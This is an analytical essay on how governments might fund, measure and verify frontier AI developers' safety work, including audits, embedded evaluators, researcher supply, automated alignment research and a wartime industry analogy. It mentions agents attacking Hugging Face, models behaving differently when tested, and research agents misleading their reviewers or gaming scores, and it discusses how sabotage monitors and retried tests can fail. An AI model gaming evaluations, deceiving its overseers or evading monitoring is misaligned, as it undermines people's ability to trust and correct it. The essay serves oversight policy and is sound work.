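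The institute could also put pressure on individual managers. In 1987, federal regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that its operators had slept on duty. The institute sharply criticised management to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left the following year. The regulator's power to close the plant made this criticism much harder to ignore. Nuclear safety improved over the following years, but federal rules also became stricter, so it is hard to say how much the institute contributed.

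Nuclear operators faced less competition than AI developers do. Most were local monopolies at the time, so a utility that spent an extra month on repairs didn't lose customers to a faster one. They could also share safety methods without helping a competitor. Frontier developers have a similar interest in preventing an accident that discredits the whole industry, but they can lose customers and a lead in research if they delay by a month.

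An AI institute would therefore need stronger sanctions than its nuclear counterpart, and the White House accord has no penalties. The mutual insurer that Trout proposes could impose some by raising premiums. For a nuclear operator, a higher premium might easily exceed the savings from postponing a repair. But a developer that believes it is months from a decisive lead would change its decision only if the premium were very large.

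## Whether safety effort can be measured and checked

To charge careless developers more, an insurer must know how careful each developer is. A tax authority that pays a safety credit has to decide which spending qualifies, and a regulator that enforces a minimum share of compute for safety has to decide which compute counts. An official who orders a company to move 20,000 chips to safety work must be able to tell whether it did. Courts that impose liability have to measure harm rather than safety effort. Market pressure requires neither measurement, because a customer who dislikes a product can leave without knowing anything about the developer's budget.

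### Relabelling

Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of research compute. It uses 50 for alignment experiments, 80 to train models to follow instructions, 40 to monitor them and 30 for security. If it at first counts only the alignment experiments as safety work and later counts all four uses, its reported safety share rises from 5 to 20 percent without any change in how it uses its compute.

Some of this relabelling is fair, because monitoring and security do help prevent serious harm. A broad but honest definition that includes them gives 120 units, or 12 percent. Counting instruction training as safety work is much more doubtful, because it is largely product work. The same company could therefore report 5, 12 or 20 percent, and outsiders who see only that number can't compare it with a rival's.

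If each unit costs $10 million, a 25 percent tax credit would pay the developer $375 million for the 150 relabelled units. A 20 percent minimum would not require the developer to do anything more. If the government ordered the developer to move 150 units to safety, it could comply on paper by relabelling them.

A regulator can catch simple relabelling by making the developer recalculate last year's share under this year's definition. In the example, last year's share also becomes 20 percent, so the apparent increase disappears. It is harder to catch a developer that adapts ordinary work to fit the definition, for instance by adding a short safety test to every capability experiment and counting the whole experiment as safety work.

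OpenAI's 20 percent pledge left unclear how the compute would be spread over time, what total the percentage applied to, and what counted as safety work. One person told Fortune, according to Quartz, that the company never settled whether it meant 20 percent in each of four years or 5 percent a year. The total may or may not have included chips on order. If OpenAI had, hypothetically, 100 units running and 200 on order, the pledge could have meant anything from 5 units a year to 60. Because the definition of safety was also in dispute, even a complete record of OpenAI's chips would not show whether it kept the pledge.

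### Rewards for work that is easy to count

Even an accurate measure can do damage once money depends on it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a paper on how to pay people who have several tasks. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on what the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching good writing.

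In a simple version of their model, an employer can measure one task but not another, and the two compete for the same person's effort. Ignoring errors in measurement, the best reward for a unit of measured work is

*b*₁ − *d* × *b*₂

where *b*₁ is the value of another unit of measured work, *b*₂ is the value of another unit of unmeasured work, and *d* is how much unmeasured work each extra measured unit displaces.

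Suppose a safety team can write papers, which its funder counts, or investigate why models deceive people, which may produce nothing countable for years. Each extra paper displaces half a unit of investigation, and a full unit is worth three papers. As a fraction of a paper's value, the best reward per paper is then 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so any bonus for papers makes the team less useful. If a unit of investigation were worth only one paper, the best reward would be 0.5.

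A government that paid for safety papers would probably get many quick, small results. If it paid for high scores on a test of deception, developers would train their models on situations that resemble the test. The same problem arises without government incentives when a developer rewards its staff for launch dates and revenue, because careful safety work is harder to measure than either.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest weakening the reward or giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A government could fund an alignment team with a fixed multi-year budget and reward a separate monitoring team for the share of bad behaviour it detects. Their warning also depends on the tasks competing. If writing papers helps the investigation, *d* is negative and a strong reward for papers is a good idea.

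### Published metrics and compute logs

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI research is automated, several of which are relevant to measuring the share of compute and staff that goes to safety work. Companies would count researchers by team and record how much compute they use for activities such as early and late training, experiments, evaluation and serving customers. Software would classify what researchers have on their screens and record how much time they spend writing code, designing experiments or reviewing the output of AI systems.

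Most of these categories don't separate safety work from capability work. Writing code for an alignment experiment and writing code for a faster model count as the same activity, and both kinds of work use "experimentation" compute. Counting researchers by team comes closest to measuring the share of effort that goes to safety, although a company can rename a team.

Companies already track their compute closely to control costs, so Chan and colleagues think it wouldn't be very hard for them to report how they divide it. But Chan and colleagues also rate this information as highly sensitive, because competitors could learn from it how much compute a company has and how well the company uses it. They suggest confidential reports to government, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry. Such totals would protect trade secrets but wouldn't show which developer neglects safety. Companies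 would also collect most of the data themselves, so outsiders would struggle to verify it. American law requires companies to disclose very little of this data, according to IFP.

The software that runs a computing cluster can keep a more precise record. It can log who started each job, how many chips the job used and for how long, but not what the job was for. Chan and colleagues suggest that a second program could label the jobs automatically, but small errors matter a lot when safety work is rare. Suppose safety work uses 50 of 1,000 units of compute, and the program recognises 90 percent of it but mislabels 5 percent of everything else as safety. The program would count 45 units correctly and 47.5 wrongly, and report safety's share as 9.25 percent instead of 5.

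The program would still be useful for tracking changes. If the true share doubled to 10 percent, the program would report 13.5 percent, so most of the increase would show up. This works only as long as the developer doesn't learn which job descriptions the program treats as safety work.

### Audits

An auditor could estimate the share of a company's computing that goes to safety without classifying every job. It could pick 400 chip-hours at random from a year's logs, trace each to its job, read the code and question whoever ran it. If the true safety share were 5 percent, the sample would give a figure between about 3 and 7 percent 19 times out of 20, which is precise enough to refute a claim of 20 percent. The auditor would also have to compare the logs with the company's chips and cloud bills, in case some jobs were missing. Agreeing beforehand on what counts as safety is harder than the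 arithmetic.

Looking for rare misbehaviour takes far more work than estimating a share. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so many records to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

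No outsider has yet audited a safety share, but from August to October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, audited how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's evidence included staff numbers, measures of training compute in many areas, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. An auditor could use much of the same data to estimate a safety share.

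METR's work also shows why relying on what companies publish is risky. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because its sample was small and its questions coarse. After seeing internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" how much research was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

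The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimates that the company's models were improving at only about twice the earlier rate. Both could be right, since faster work by individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Still, a government that judged safety teams by their own estimates of their output could be badly misled.

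The public can't check METR's conclusions very well either. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said publishing the details could help others go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That concern is reasonable for details about what causes a speed-up, but it applies much less to a single percentage showing how much effort goes to safety.

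### Verifying what a data centre does

Within one country, a government can use the law to demand the logs, question staff under oath and punish false reports. Lawsuits can also expose records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case proceeds, budgets and requests for compute could become evidence.

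None of this works on a foreign developer, so an international agreement would need technical verification. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes one design. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors could check whether the snapshots matched the record. They would also need to track chip sales, so that nobody could train a model on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

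This could show that a data centre ran the training it declared, and how large the run was. It would be much less useful for measuring the share of compute that goes to safety. Training a model to be honest and training it to write better code may involve nearly identical arithmetic on the same chips for the same time. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look at the data and the purpose of the run, which developers most want to keep secret.

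The equipment is also still in development. IFP wants CAISI and the industry to form a consortium that would build hardware test sites and a fully verifiable data centre. Limits on total training would be easier to verify with this equipment than minimums for safety work, so it is better suited to pacing than to a rule about how developers divide their research.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

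In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. These evaluators are better placed than other outsiders to find out how much compute and staff the companies devote to safety.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators get less; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs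 Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR could probably look into how Anthropic divides its resources, since METR's findings can cover the company's practices. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information that can't be shared publicly, so METR might learn what share of resources goes to safety but be unable to publish it.

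OpenAI announced narrower assignments on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
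| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |

None of the four assignments covers how OpenAI divides its compute or staff. Mowshowitz points out that none involves checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, and he considers the access far short of what Altman promised.

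The limits on interviews are a particular problem for anyone studying resources. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, and none of the evaluators can read internal Slack messages, according to an NPR report carried in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

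Outsiders learned of the Superalignment team's chip shortage from people familiar with its work. Such sources may now be more cautious. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, says former colleagues are afraid to talk to third parties, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns.

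Evaluators have some protection against a company that wants to hide bad results. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a right to explain publicly what limited its work. A government or an insurer could build on these arrangements by asking the same evaluators to sample the compute logs, but that would require the companies' consent or a new law.

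### Testing results instead

Supporters of rules on results want governments to test whether AI models are safe, rather than measure how much effort developers put into safety. They compare this to inspecting a bridge by checking whether it will carry its load. They argue that relabelling other work as safety work doesn't help a model pass a test, and that developers who find a cheaper way to make their models safe shouldn't have to spend more to meet a quota.

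The quality of a developer's monitoring can be measured fairly well. Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counting how often the developer's safeguards catch it. A developer whose monitors catch 95 percent of these attempts has better monitoring than one whose monitors catch 50 percent, regardless of how much each spent. The exercise doesn't measure how often a model would attempt sabotage without being told to.

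Tests of whether a model itself is safe are much weaker. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 60 percent of the time, and the developer makes trivial changes and tries again after each failure. If the results are independent, the model has a 92 percent chance of passing within five attempts. Developers can also train on questions like those in the test. Many frontier models recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, so a good result may be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. The tests themselves need checking, which is the purpose of Transluce's assignment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

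Long-term alignment research is especially hard to test because it is meant to control systems that don't exist yet, so no test of today's models can show whether it will succeed. An audit of compute and staff can't show that either, but it can establish whether a developer is doing the research at all.

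## Whether money can buy more safety researchers

If an auditor finds that a developer has too few people working on alignment, neither a subsidy nor an order creates more people who know how to do the work. If only a few hundred people have the skills, a tax credit may mostly raise their pay. Under a legal minimum for safety staff, every developer would bid for the same people, and a government that assigned them directly would have no more of them to assign.

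### Where extra research money goes

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used survey data on wages to study the effects of increases in US government research spending. Most research spending pays salaries, and the supply of scientists responds only weakly to pay. He found that government spending raised scientists' wages significantly, particularly in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to Postrel, in *rerouting the pork barrel*, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, didn't get the same rises. That contrast makes it more likely that public money, rather than a general boom in engineers' pay, caused the rises.

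A significant fraction of the extra money therefore went to higher pay for the same people. Goolsbee calculates that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If the same correction applied to tax credits, a dollar of credit that seems to produce a dollar of research would produce only 67 to 77 cents' worth.

Suppose spending on safety staff rises by 50 percent, and the number of qualified people grows half as fast as pay in percentage terms. If pay and staff both start at 1, staff is then roughly the square root of pay, and total spending is pay times staff:

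pay × √pay = 1.5

If spending on safety staff rises by 50 percent and pay grows twice as fast as the number of staff, pay rises by about 31 percent (1.5^(2/3) = 1.31) and staff by only about 14 percent (1.5^(1/3) = 1.14). On the same assumption, doubling the staff would require four times the pay and eight times the spending. If the number of staff instead grew twice as fast as pay, the same 50 percent increase in spending would raise staff by about 31 percent and pay by about 14 percent. The supply of researchers usually responds more over ten years than over one, because higher pay attracts students who need time to train, but this would help little if dangerous systems arrived by 2028.

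Higher pay also affects employers who receive no public money. Goolsbee's example is a computer manufacturer that must pay its engineers more because government contracts have raised the going rate. In AI safety, the equivalent employers are universities and nonprofits, so a subsidy to frontier developers could draw researchers away from the organisations that check on those developers.

METR already has trouble hiring. Its founder, Beth Barnes, says that it can raise the money it needs but is short of people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report relaying a Business Insider interview. METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year. The six people it sent to work inside Anthropic are about a sixth of that number, so it could not do the same at many more companies. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI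 systems?* also reported METR's hiring difficulty in September. But METR competes with companies that can add valuable shares to a similar salary, so its vacancies may partly reflect better offers elsewhere.

### How many people there are

In 2025, roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and similar subjects, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures add up rough staff estimates for a little over 100 organisations, and they miss many academics and company researchers who do safety work under another name. The technical total grew by about 21 percent a year, a rate that would double it about every three and a half years, but Anthropic's spending on compute has grown far faster.

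Many more people want to work in AI safety. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than the field employed a year earlier. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. MATS, one of the best-known, reports that about 80 percent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. That share may be lower for shorter or less selective programmes.

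Jobs can stay unfilled despite thousands of trainees because employers mostly lack experienced people. A new researcher needs someone to suggest a manageable problem and notice when a result is an artefact of the experiment, and every employer wants the people who can do that. Government could pay for training instead of hiring. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (Romer, 2001) considers this choice for scientists and engineers in general. In AI safety, the money would probably do most good if it paid experienced researchers to supervise, since more training places without supervisors would only increase the number of trainees waiting.

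### Moving engineers who are already there

Supporters of reallocation reasonably reply that developers already employ thousands of able engineers and can move some of them to safety work without having to outbid a rival. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed the July letter on pacing, about twice the number of technical safety researchers in the 2025 count, though some of them probably do safety work already. If a developer has 2,000 technical staff, of whom 100 work on safety, moving another 100 would double its safety staff and take only about 5 percent of the people doing other work.

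Whether those engineers would be any good at safety work depends on the task. Someone who builds fast, reliable training software can do the same for an alignment team on the first day. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who used to direct grants for technical AI safety, said in an 80,000 Hours interview that a big chunk of safety research looks very similar to ordinary machine learning research. People can also become experienced fairly quickly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI with 28 experienced safety researchers. To be recruited, they needed a year in the field and a relevant paper, and on average they had two and a half years.

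Evidence from people who have switched fields is mostly anecdotal. Ilya Sutskever was known for making neural networks more capable before he co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, but few engineers have his ability. Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers to security better shows what a company can do at scale, though it doesn't show how soon they became useful. Governments have also redirected scientists in wartime, but often to work close to what they were already doing.

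A sudden move could even reduce output at first. If each of the 100 newcomers does half as much useful work as an experienced researcher and takes up a tenth of an experienced researcher's time, the original team of 100 gains the work of 50 people and loses that of 10. Output rises by 40 percent instead of doubling. If each newcomer does only a fifth as much and takes up a quarter of a researcher's time, the team gains 20 and loses 25, so output falls by 5 percent. A developer that moves people steadily before an emergency would therefore do much better than one that waits for an order and moves them all in a week.

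### Redirecting AI labour

All these calculations assume that people do the research. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI systems for a growing part of their safety work, including making later systems safe. Cotra discussed this plan in October 2025, when she was an adviser at the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. She has since joined METR.

The plan needs a period in which AI systems are good enough to transform safety research but not yet too powerful to control. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (80000_Hours, 2026) reports that Cotra thinks the default time between automated AI research and uncontrollably powerful AI might be "perhaps a year or less". She would much prefer ten years or more. If the change took only days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything.

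She thinks the plan will most likely fail because developers don't carry it out. None has said what fraction of its AI or human labour it would move to safety at that point, and each would be under enormous pressure to stay ahead of its rivals. A company whose AI labour is equivalent to 100,000 very able human researchers might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety. That could be more than its human safety team, but only 0.1% of the total.

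The period she describes may be closer than she expected. In the interview, she estimated that AI would start to outperform the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. But Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributes about 80 percent of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI, though that speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. This is still some way from AI doing research without people.

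If AI does most of the research, compute replaces expertise as the scarce input. An AI system could switch from speeding up a training run to working on an alignment experiment the same day, with no recruitment, visa or pay rise. A developer could move 10,000 of those 100,000 AI researchers to safety in about the time it takes to change their instructions and allocate the chips. Outside funders would benefit too. Cotra says that more than 80 percent of her employer's grant money paid people's salaries, and she expects that in a few years most of it might be better spent on renting chips or buying access to AI models. Extra demand would still raise the price of compute, but developers could reassign chips to safety work faster than people could learn to do it.

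A company isn't more willing to move AI labour to safety work just because the move is technically easy. Cotra doubts that a large corporation can change direction abruptly, so she would like developers to increase the AI labour they use for safety year by year. Optimists answer that even a constant share might be enough. If a developer always gives safety 5 percent of its AI labour, that labour becomes more capable as the models do, and alignment research speeds up along with everything else. Alignment research might even speed up more than capability research if capability research needs bigger experiments and runs short of chips first. But a constant share is enough only if AI is about as good at safety research as at capability research.

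### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen and colleagues' study is a good test of the optimists' case, at least for problems that existing tests can score. Published in August 2026, it comes from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley. It covers ten failures:

- agreeing with a user's false belief
- complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards
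- obeying instructions hidden in a document
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a stand-in for a goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the answers of a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. The score on each test was

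(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that left any one test unimproved therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. The program also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvements were often far from complete. In two sycophancy runs that Chen and colleagues used to check their set-up, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

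The 28 human researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, each working for up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people submitted one version and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Researchers at frontier developers, with more time and better resources, might also have done better than the 28.

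The price difference is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a human researcher earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 a researcher earned in an eight-hour day. The chips for training the small models are extra, but at $3 an hour they would not change the comparison much.

In another comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents depended heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on a single published approach, and removing the literature survey cut the score from 29 to 21 percent, though in only one run. People had also built the tests. The agents were very good at testing and combining known ideas, which is a large part of research, but the study provides much less evidence about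 whether they could start a new line of research.

Chen and colleagues also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours of work and with only about 2,400 training examples, the improved version reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This suggests that part of a safety team's routine work could soon become very cheap. It doesn't mean that AI can replace the team, because the early version had already had some alignment training and the score covers only the same ten failures.

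### Who checks the results

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of Britain's AI Security Institute, explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why success on these ten failures may not carry over to the hardest safety problems. Capability researchers can train a model, score it on a test, change something and try again. Safety researchers ultimately want to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it that chance. They have to judge from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and experts often disagree about what that evidence means.

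AI systems learn fastest where success is quick to recognise, which is one reason they are so good at programming. Automation could therefore speed up capability research more than the safety research that matters most. Chen and colleagues share this worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days. If automation does favour capability research, a developer that kept giving 5 percent of its AI labour to safety would see its safety work fall steadily behind.

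Bowkis and colleagues also worry about mistakes that nobody notices, even when the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. Some are unlike human errors. For example, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test" and so alert the model being tested that it is in a test. Studies by copies of the same model may also share a blind spot. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. The chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 5 if they all fail for the same reason.

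Deliberate cheating was rare in Chen and colleagues' study. Their monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most were agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight involved trying to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might have tampered with the scoring.

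Checking AI research carefully would again require people who are in short supply. Reading all 1,601 papers that the agents produced in one study, at an hour each, would take the 28 human researchers about a week and a half. If 100,000 AI researchers each finished a project every week, and each of the 600 people in the 2025 count could check one, 0.6 percent of the projects would be checked. Reviewers could take samples or use other AI systems to help, but they would then have to know how far to trust those systems. Cotra describes the same dilemma, in which people slow the work down if they check everything but may hand control to AI systems that don't deserve it if they don't. A developer with a year to spare could buy a great deal of AI research, but its most experienced reviewers would mostly be people who had entered the field before the year began.

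## What the wartime mobilisation of American industry shows

The American government used both incentives and commands on the same companies during the war economy of 1940 to 1945, which allows a rough comparison between the two. From the summer of 1940 until late 1941, it mostly paid companies to make weapons. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it also ordered them to stop making many civilian goods and later rationed the metals that nearly every factory needed.

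The United States started with a very small arms industry. Wanek recounts in *Arsenal in Transition* (2026) that the Army built only 35 tanks between 1920 and 1935, all with hand tools. In 1939, President Roosevelt rejected a War Department plan for one powerful agency to direct the economy, partly because such controls would have been unpopular in peacetime. In May 1940, he set up an advisory commission, made up largely of business executives, that could negotiate with companies but couldn't compel them.

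### Paying companies to make weapons

Companies had good reasons to avoid defence work. A tank factory might be worthless once peace returned, and car sales were recovering well from the Depression. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wrote in his diary in August 1940 that a capitalist country preparing for war had to let business make money from it. The government therefore took on most of the financial risk.

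A law of October 1940 let companies deduct the cost of new defence plant from their taxable profits over five years instead of over its longer useful life. For a $10 million factory normally written off over 20 years, the yearly deduction would rise from $500,000 to $2 million. At a tax rate of 50 percent, the company would pay $750,000 less tax in each of the first five years. It would lose the later deductions, but it would recover its money while the war orders lasted. Reviewing applications for this treatment was one of the first real powers the advisory commission acquired, according to *Laying Administrative Foundations*, a chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's official history.

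Many contracts also protected companies against rising costs, because nobody knew what it would cost to mass-produce a new bomber. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, a company might estimate that a batch of aircraft would cost $100 million and agree a fee of $5 million. If the batch cost $130 million, the government would reimburse all approved costs and the fee would stay at $5 million. This protected the company from losses but gave it little reason to control costs. The War Department later renegotiated contracts to recover excess profits.

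The government also paid for many of the factories. In August 1940 it set up the Defense Plant Corporation to finance plants that private companies would run. *When the Government Owned Factories*, in American Affairs, quotes a former executive of the corporation, who recalled that it advanced more than $11 billion in three or four years. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official air force history, reports that the government paid almost 90 percent of the cost of expansion and conversion in the aircraft industry.

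The Justice Department relaxed its enforcement of antitrust law so that competitors could cooperate on defence. For example, oil companies helped plan national supplies through official industry committees. After Pearl Harbor, car makers shared patents and manufacturing secrets with one another.

These incentives expanded capacity quickly. Military aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 19,000 in 1941, and the air force history largely credits the capacity added in those two years for the success of the later programme. But the incentives covered almost the whole cost of a factory, which is far more generous than the 25 percent tax credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted for AI safety research.

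### Why car makers kept making cars

Incentives did much less to free the factories, workers and materials that companies were already using profitably. In 1940 the car industry used more steel, rubber and nickel than any other civilian industry, and only 8 percent of its workforce had moved to defence production. Alfred Sloan of General Motors worried about paying to convert his plants and then to convert them back, according to EBSCO. Henry Ford, who opposed American involvement in the war, refused a contract to make engines for the Royal Air Force.

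A company could accept defence work without making fewer cars if the government built it a new factory. By October 1941, car makers planned to do 62 percent of their defence work in new government-funded plants and 38 percent in converted ones. The new plants still competed with car production for steel, machine tools and skilled workers.

Walter Reuther, an official of the car workers' union, wanted to convert the existing factories. In a radio broadcast in December 1940, he said the industry used only half of its maximum capacity over the year and that the other half could make aircraft. The Auckland Star (1940) reported that his plan would produce 500 fighters a day after six months of preparation. Councils of workers, managers and officials would have overseen the work, which gave the companies another reason to dislike the plan.

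The Auckland Star's *Plan Too Ambitious?* (1941) reported that production experts called the plan to build 500 aircraft a day impractical because there weren't enough machine tools or aluminium products, and because many car plants already had other defence work. They were right about the number, which would have meant at least 150,000 aircraft a year. The whole country made about 96,000 in 1944, its best year.

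Reuther was closer to the truth about conversion. Estimates of how much of the industry's plant could make weapons ranged from 15 to 50 percent, with the companies' figures at the low end. A Senate committee later noted that the companies changed their minds about this only after the government had made car production impossible. Wanek finds no direct evidence that the companies deliberately misled officials, but they had an obvious interest in a low estimate, and officials had to rely on the companies for figures.

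In April 1941, William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who was leading the government's production effort, persuaded car makers to cut output by 20 percent for six months from August. But he measured the cut against a year of record production, so it had little effect on sales. A rival agency then announced a compulsory cut of 50 percent without consulting him, and the two agencies settled on 43 percent over a full year. An AI developer could keep a similar voluntary promise to cut capability work by measuring the cut against an inflated baseline.

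Knudsen's caution was understandable. If he had stopped car production before the weapons contracts were ready, he would have put people out of work without getting any more tanks. He also didn't know how much the armed services needed in total. Planning was as much a problem as corporate resistance, and an order to stop making cars in early 1941 might have done a good deal of harm.

### The order to stop

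In January 1942 the government banned civilian car production. Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II* credits the order to Leon Henderson, the federal price administrator, and says it took effect on 1 February. Wanek credits the War Production Board, a new agency with authority over civilian industry and the supply of materials. The board dealt with the matter at its first meeting, according to Wanek.

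The effect was fast. Defence work in the industry grew by 46 percent in two months, and by July about 95 percent of the industry was working on defence. Time later reported that Detroit had 505,000 people making arms, compared with a peak of 498,000 before Pearl Harbor. By the end of 1942, about 60 orders restricted the production of nearly 1,000 consumer products.

The order worked quickly partly because of earlier incentives. Factories that the government had started paying for in 1940 and 1941 were ready or nearly ready, and companies had experience with defence contracts. The ban took away car makers' profitable civilian business, but they could immediately sell to the armed services instead.

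Conversion was still hard. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines, and the small companies that made such tools took six to twelve months to deliver. Designs also kept changing, and Ford spent 290,000 hours retooling for 372 changes to the initial design of the B-24 bomber. It later made the aircraft in batches so it could keep producing one version while preparing for the next.

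Between July 1940 and July 1945, the United States produced 296,429 aircraft, 88,410 tanks and about 2.7 million machine guns. At their peak in late 1943 and early 1944, American factories were making almost as many munitions as all the country's allies and enemies combined, according to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*.

### Why priority ratings failed

Banning car production freed steel, but somebody still had to decide whether it went to tanks, ships or aircraft. The government at first used priority ratings. Suppliers filled high-rated orders before low-rated ones, so military work came first.

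This works as long as only a few orders have the highest rating. Suppose a mill can produce 100 tons of steel and has top-rated orders for 150. The ratings don't determine which customers should wait. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the Bureau of the Budget's history, explains that a manufacturer in that position had to fill the orders by date. The Navy might therefore get electrical equipment for ships it wouldn't launch for another year, while the Army waited for equipment it needed at once.

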